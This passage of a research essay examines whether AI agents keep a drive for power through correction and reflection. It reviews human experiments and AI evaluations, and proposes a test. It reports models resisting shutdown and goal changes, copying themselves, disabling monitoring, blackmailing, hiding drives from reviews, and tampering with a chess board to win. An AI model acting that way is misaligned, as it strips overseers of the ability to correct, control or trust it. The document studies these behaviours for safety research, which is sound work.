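The disposition to accept correction may not have to withstand unlimited reflection. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need AI systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to the extreme, particularly at intermediate levels of capability. If an agent stays corrigible for two years, its engineers have that long to find its drive for power. Once they remove the drive, it can no longer undermine the disposition. This works only if they look for the drive in time, and they have less time if the agent gains abilities quickly.

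Some people doubt that trained systems reason like this. One commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, writing at the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, argued that theories about utility functions are a bad guide to how language models behave, and that the models' actual problems are mostly not about resisting correction. This was a fair challenge to theorems about ideal agents, which don't show how a neural network combines its learned tendencies. But the commenter was judging the models of 2025, which had fewer opportunities to resist than more capable successors would have. And a model without a clear utility function could still have a corrigible disposition that gives way under pressure.

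### Gathering power for other people

A corrigible agent may have good reasons to gather power. Potham and Harms's agent, for example, has the explicit task of empowering its principals. If a corrigible agent's principals want a project finished quickly, it may reserve a thousand processors for them. An agent that liked processors for their own sake could do the same and truthfully give the same explanation, since the processors would be useful to its principals.

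The two agents should behave differently when the company could hold the power itself. Suppose it takes a minute to transfer the processors to a pool that staff control, and the staff could manage them just as well. An agent that wants only to empower its principals would make the transfer, while an agent with a drive for power would tend to find reasons against it, such as the risk of a staff mistake. Sometimes that reason would be true, so a single refusal would show little. A long series of refusals in cases where the staff turned out to manage well would be more suspicious.

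An agent can also keep its principals' authority intact while making them unlikely to use it. *The Veto Variable* describes an override that people formally have but never use. Without disobeying anyone, the compute agent might organise every project around reserves that only it knows how to allocate. The engineers could retrain it at any time, but a week without it would cost the company so much that they never do. A demanding version of corrigibility would forbid this because it requires the agent to preserve people's ability to correct it. But ordinary useful work also makes people depend on whoever does it, and it is hard to say how much dependence is too much.

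The principals may also not want to remove the drive. Harms warns that a corrigible AI is very vulnerable to misuse. If the company's managers want power for themselves, they may be glad that their agent enjoys acquiring it and tell the engineers to leave the drive alone.

### Drives that nobody finds

An agent can't disclose a drive that it doesn't know it has. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the compute agent recognises its liking for processors in a self-review, and a 20% chance that the engineers find it independently. Even if the agent is perfectly corrigible and the engineers always remove any drive they learn of, there is a 56% chance that the liking remains. If they repeated the review every month and the reviews were independent, that chance would fall below one in a thousand within a year. But the same agent and engineers probably have the same blind spots in each review, and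 may keep mistaking the drive for prudence.

The agent can help engineers correct it without understanding its own motives. It could report that it set aside 1,000 reserves last year and needed ten of them, and let the engineers work out why. Such a report is harder for the agent to distort with excuses than an account of its motives would be. But it wouldn't reveal a drive that had not yet affected the agent's behavior, such as one that would appear only when the agent had to give up resources at the end of a project.

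An attempt to remove the drive may also fail in a way that is hard to detect. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, distinguishes an AI that has no wish to continue existing from one that has only learned not to express the wish. Similarly, if the engineers reward the compute agent for reporting that it no longer likes spare processors, it may stop liking them or only learn to say so. Mao scored 600 texts by AI models for signs that the writer accepts ceasing to exist, but a model that had learned to hide its wish to continue could produce similar texts. The agent might even believe its own report, in which case a disposition to accept correction would not lead it to disclose anything more.

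### Which disposition came first

The order in which an agent learns the drive and the disposition may affect whether correction works, though what follows is conjecture. If the compute agent acquires its drive for power first, and understands training well enough to foresee that it will be trained to accept correction, it may regard that training as a threat. It could then learn to behave as its trainers want while they are watching. If it learns to accept correction first, it may report its liking for processors while the liking is still weak and easy to remove.

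The order in which an agent learns the two tendencies should matter much less if the agent doesn't understand that it is in training. Such an agent can't plan to protect its drive, so whichever tendency receives more reinforcement could become the stronger one. Order might still matter if an early tendency shapes the agent's later experiences. For example, an agent that learned early to ask before taking resources would less often receive reward for taking them without permission.

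Teaching the disposition early doesn't make it permanent either. Suppose the developers first teach an agent to accept correction, then train it for months on long tasks that go better when it gathers resources and avoids interruptions. The later training could gradually weaken the disposition, even if the agent never decides to resist anyone. To find out whether it had, the developers would have to test the disposition again after the long tasks, when the agent has more to lose by accepting correction.

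## What has been measured in AI systems and in people

To find out whether someone values control for its own sake, an experimenter has to remove every other reason for wanting it. This is hard because being in charge usually brings other things, such as money, status or a better decision. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment that does this. The experiment bears on the assumption behind the four premises, that power can become an end as well as a means, and on premise 2, because it measures in money how much a liking for control takes from a person's other values.

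### What people give up to stay in charge

In each round, a principal and an agent have a project that may succeed or fail. Whoever holds the decision right picks one of two versions of the project, chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, and pays for the effort. The effort level is the percentage chance of success. The principal holds the right at first. She sets a minimum effort, and the right passes to the agent if the agent has chosen at least that much.

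In one of the ten games, failure pays the principal 100 points. Success pays her 180 in the version she prefers and 140 in the version the agent prefers. An effort of e costs e²/100 points. If she keeps the right to decide, her best effort is 40, which gives her an expected 116 points after costs. An agent who made the same effort on the other version would also give her an expected 116, because the agent would bear the cost of the effort. If she cares only about her expected points, she should set the minimum effort she requires from the agent at 40. If she sets it at 60 instead, she keeps the right even when the agent would have made an effort of 59 and brought her an expected total of nearly 124 points, so she gives up almost 8 points to stay in charge.

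She might have done this because she dislikes risk, or because she cares what the agent earns. Bartling and colleagues therefore added a second part in which nobody delegates anything. The principal sees two lotteries. One has the payoffs and chances she would have faced by keeping the right, and the other has those she would have faced if the agent had just met her minimum. For each lottery, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of playing. Her attitudes to risk and to the other person's earnings affect both parts, so the gap between the two payments should reflect only the value of holding the right:

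intrinsic value = (payment for delegation lottery − payment for control lottery) / payment for control lottery.

For the principal who demanded 60 and cares only about expected points, this is (124 − 116)/116, or about 7%.

Bartling and colleagues found that people placed a significantly positive intrinsic value on decision rights. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants, some deciding alone and others in pairs. The results for those who decided alone did not differ significantly from the original results on any measure. The main doubt is that the method can't distinguish a principal who sets her minimum too high because she misunderstands the game from one who enjoys being in charge, and repeating the same design doesn't resolve this.

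People may also value the right to decide without valuing power. For example, someone may want to choose her own project but not anyone else's. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive.

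Other experiments have isolated power more directly. *Preferences for power* introduces a game in which a substantial fraction of participants accepted lower payoffs to determine what someone else received, with no benefit to themselves. Mistakes and confusion did not explain their choices. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) found such preferences in general population samples from six countries, with large differences between individuals. These results are compatible with those from France and Japan, because a minority can care a great deal about power while the average effect stays too small to detect, and because power may matter little to people deciding about their own project.

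The pairs in the experiment by Buffat and colleagues come closest in this research to a test of reflection. Two people had to agree on each decision and could discuss it in a chat. On average, pairs valued the decision right as much as individuals did. But pairs that communicated well and agreed easily valued it about two fifths as much, often not significantly more than zero, while pairs in conflict valued it about twice as much. Perhaps having to explain a choice to a partner weakens a liking that has no other justification, which would count against the drive surviving reflection. However, Buffat and colleagues sorted the pairs after the experiment, using a questionnaire and the chats, so the difference may instead arise because people who care little about control find it easier to agree.

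### Why people are weak evidence about trained agents

Mill thought people acquire their love of power during their lives, by associating power with the wishes it satisfies. The experiments show that some adults have this love of power, but not how they acquired it. Natural selection may have favoured ancestors who liked being in charge, in which case people didn't have to value power as a means before valuing it as an end. The compute agent has no such ancestors, so it learned whatever it likes from its training data and from the rewards its developers chose.

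Some evidence suggests that upbringing or culture affects people's attitudes to control. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that people in nine countries often preferred to make a choice themselves when doing so had no practical benefit, but the strength of this preference differed starkly between countries. These differences are consistent with learning, though not necessarily the kind Mill described. A child might copy the attitude from adults who already have it.

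Language models could also copy the desire for control from the human writing they learn from. A model that valued control for this reason would have an accidental value, but because the value came from imitation, it would not be evidence about whether reinforcement turns means into ends. The human results show that it is possible to value power as an end and that doing so can lead someone to give up money, but they don't show how likely training is to produce such a value.

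### Does reinforcement learning strengthen convergent behaviour?

If Turner's argument is right, reinforcement will strengthen power-seeking when power helps complete the tasks. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tracked related behaviour through the training of one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies from many stages. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks that a program can make, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

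Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. Another AI model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for such reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a positive. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then scored the same responses. The last column of the table below, calculated for this report, shows what the agreement would have been if the second judge had found no positives.

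| Stage of training | Positives out of 76 | Share | Agreement between judges | Agreement if second judge found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The share rose early in training, then fell to less than half its starting level. Between the first copy and the last, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and only 3 changed the other way. If both directions had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the count fell from 27 to 17. Alparslan and colleagues tested that model only at the first and last of these stages, so they could have missed an early rise.

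The paper describes the agreement between the two judges as moderate and treats its high level for the final model as some support for the decline. The last two columns suggest otherwise, because the second judge seems to have scored nearly every response as negative at every stage, so agreement rose simply because the first judge found fewer positives. The judges' scores also suggest this, since the average gap between them equalled the first judge's average score both after imitation (0.303) and at the end (0.224). Whether the second judge was far stricter or something went wrong with its scoring, the evidence for the rise and the fall comes from one judge. That judge's average score also fell by only about a quarter, less than the count of positives did.

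Even if the decline is real, it is only weak evidence against Turner's argument. A model can solve a mathematics problem without reserving processors or gaining access to anything, so training on such problems rarely rewards doing either. The compute agent, by contrast, trained on jobs that crashed, where spare capacity helped. The result does count against the simpler view that any reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. But the benchmark measures what a model writes about a situation, not what it values, and none of its six groups of tasks is mainly about accumulating resources.

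### Do models act to keep their goals?

According to Premise 4, a drive for power helps to protect itself, and how hard the drive is to remove depends partly on whether the agent resists. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), a study of what the word "I" means to a language model, measured how readily models accept changes to their goals and preferences. Hao and Ho trained several versions of each of five openly available models, using 1,200 short dialogues per version. One version learned that it is its objective, whatever that may be, and that it ends when no system pursues that objective. Another learned the same about its preferences. Others learned to identify with their parameters, the running process or their whole family of models. The dialogues did not say that ending would be bad, and Hao and Ho removed any that expressed a wish or an intention.

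Each version then read about a maintainer who wanted to replace one of these things and leave the rest alone. The scenario stated that the change would not affect performance, reliability or cost, so the model had no work-related reason to refuse. After training, models that identified with their objective rejected a new objective 8 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Models that identified with their preferences rejected new ones 24 points more often. Training also made models more likely to accept most changes to things they did not identify with.

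Models that identified with their objective were also more willing to be shut down when an identical copy would take over their work. They approved their own shutdown in 95% of the responses that reached a decision, compared with 47% for the untrained models. Such a model has little to lose from shutdown if the copy would go on pursuing the objective.

Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor, although the operator had instructed them only to develop it. In 96% of responses, the untrained models chose a successor that follows the operator. Models that identified with their preferences made that choice in only 41% of responses, and in 43% they chose to train the successor as their own continuation. A value could therefore outlast the model that holds it, even if the model doesn't resist any change to itself.

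In all of these tests, the models chose between labelled options in a short text and had no power to carry out their choices. Hao and Ho used a single random seed, so repeating the training might give different numbers. The models may also have been answering as a character in human writing would, which is a simpler explanation than a new value. The training text described a certain change as the end of the models, and human writing is full of characters who don't want to end.

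If the models did acquire something like a value, it is closer to the wish to *remain* power-seeking than to the drive for power itself. It would protect any preference a model had, whether a taste for polished stones or a drive for power. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can make a model guard its values, but not the conclusion's claim that a drive for power survives better than other drives.

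Some tests have measured actions instead of stated choices. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews an Apollo Research evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had a strongly worded goal and found messages saying that it would soon be replaced. In about 2% of tests, it tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement. In about 5%, it tried to disable its monitoring, but this fell below 1% without the strong wording. In a separate test, where its goal conflicted with what the user wanted, it secretly altered the results in 19% of cases.

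The main confound is that the model may have read its instructions as asking it to protect the goal they had just given it. Apollo treated the evaluation as a test of what the model could do, not what it would tend to do. The results show that an assigned goal can lead to self-protection, which is instrumental convergence in the ordinary sense. They don't show whether the model valued anything for its own sake.

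Training can make such behaviour rarer. According to Chin, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and attempts at blackmail in one test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In later Claude models the rate was at or near zero. Chin argues that the underlying motive will appear in other forms, and cites four further kinds of bad behaviour that Anthropic found. But one of these was helping a user commit fraud, which isn't obviously connected to protecting a goal. The four may have different causes, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the training removed a motive or only one way of acting on it.

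### Shutdown, unclear instructions and unfinished work

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) observes that researchers often use resistance to shutdown as a stand-in for power-seeking. Such resistance bears on premise 1, since staying switched on helps with most goals, and on premise 4, since an agent that can't be stopped is harder to correct. But an agent might resist for other reasons, such as not understanding that it should stop, wanting to finish its task, or valuing staying on for its own sake.

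In the best-known test, by Palisade Research, a model worked through a series of mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a script that shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* explains that a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 when it had one. Adding that one-sentence instruction therefore removed about nine tenths of the resistance, which suggests that in most of these runs the model was treating the script as another obstacle to the task.

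Unclear instructions don't fully explain the resistance. In October 2025, Palisade repeated the test with instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance fell but persisted in several models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered in about 90% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that the results for the other twelve models, most of those tested, might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. With such large differences between models, resistance more likely depends on how a company trained its model than on how capable the model is.

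Palisade suggested that training could have this effect because reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming rewards the right final answer, so a model may learn to get round whatever stands between it and that answer. This learned habit of finishing tasks need not involve any interest in staying on. Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. A wish to survive could explain this, but so could a wish only to finish the problems, because a model could still finish them after a temporary shutdown but not after a permanent one.

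A better test would make sure that the work gets done whether or not the model is shut down. Hao and Ho came close to this when they asked untrained models to approve their own shutdown and hand the work to an equally good substitute from another series. The models refused in 42% of the responses that reached a decision. However, the proposal included deleting the model's parameters, and a cautious assistant might refuse to approve any irreversible deletion, whether of itself or of a customer's files.

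A system may also seek control over its surroundings purely as a means to another goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes AI agents that played chess against a powerful program and occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after learning that they could not win by normal play. If they had liked control over the board for its own sake, they would have had much the same reason to take it when they could win fairly. They did it more when they needed it to win, which suggests an instrumental motive.

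### An experiment that offers to remove the drive

None of these experiments gave a system a known drive for power, let it reflect on the drive, and offered to remove it. They therefore don't directly test the argument's conclusion, and they don't test Turner's two predictions either. A direct test of the conclusion would need a drive for power of known strength, a second accidental value of equal strength, and a way to make power useful or useless.

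Parts of such an experiment have already been done. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from example dialogues to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. To see whether the trait extended beyond the examples, another AI model questioned them for up to eight turns in each of 36 scenarios, and a judge scored the transcripts. The control models had also learned to recommend continued operation, though without a personal stake in it, so a test of a drive for power would need a cleaner comparison.

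The doubling example could supply one. An agent runs a small simulated business with 100 units of money, which either double in each of three periods or don't grow at all. It spends money on customers' projects, which stand for R. The experimenters train one set of copies of the agent to like holding money and another set to like polished stones, so that the two likings don't interfere with each other. They adjust the training until each copy puts a fifth of its available money toward its liking at each opportunity. A different stone goes on sale each period, so that an agent that likes stones can't satisfy that liking just as well by waiting.

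The agent then sees accurate records of what its liking leads it to do, and predicts how the business would do with and without that liking. Finally, the experimenters offer to remove the liking for a price, which they raise until the agent declines. If the agent reasons well and judges by R alone, the highest price it accepts should equal C(A), the cost of keeping the value.

| How the agent reflects | Money doubles three times: price for removing the drive / the taste | Money doesn't grow: price for removing the drive / the taste |
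|---|---|---|
| Judges by its remaining values | 160 / about 472 | 20 / 20 |
| Judges by all its values | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Judges by its remaining values, but makes excuses for the drive | below 160 / about 472 | below 20 / 20 |

In the first row, the drive has an advantage only while holding money is useful, as premises 1 to 3 predict. In the second, the agent keeps both values whatever happens, for reasons unrelated to convergence. The third row is the worrying one, because the drive would keep its advantage after power had stopped being useful. An agent that paid the same price to remove both values when money doubled would be evidence against the whole argument.

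The same set-up could distinguish the three ways a drive may survive. An agent that merely tolerates the drive will not give anything up to have it removed. An agent that wants to keep it should give something up to get it back after the experimenters delete it. To test whether an agent would defend the drive, the experimenters could announce that they will remove it without asking for anything in return, and give the agent a harmless way to obstruct them.

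How the agent acquires the drive also matters. Training on example dialogues is quick, but it may teach a model only to talk as if it liked money, and it would skip the disputed step in which a means becomes an end. The experimenters should therefore train a second set of agents by reinforcement on jobs where holding money usually helps. They would then check whether any of these agents keep holding money when they know it is useless. A negative result would also be informative. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a similarly structured experiment that varies how much a model gains by finishing a task separately from how much is at stake in following a rule. That experiment would also test whether behavior learned from human feedback persists after later training that rewards only finished tasks. Such training is how long projects might weaken a disposition to accept correction.

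Language models, unlike the invented agents, were trained on a great deal of text about power-hungry AI, and may pay to lose a "drive for power" because they have learned that this is the approved answer. The experimenters could describe both likings in neutral terms, as a tendency to hold money and a tendency to buy stones, and check whether the choice changes with the labels. They would also have to carry out each removal and test the agent afterwards, since an agent that has learned to say it no longer likes money may still hold some of its money back.
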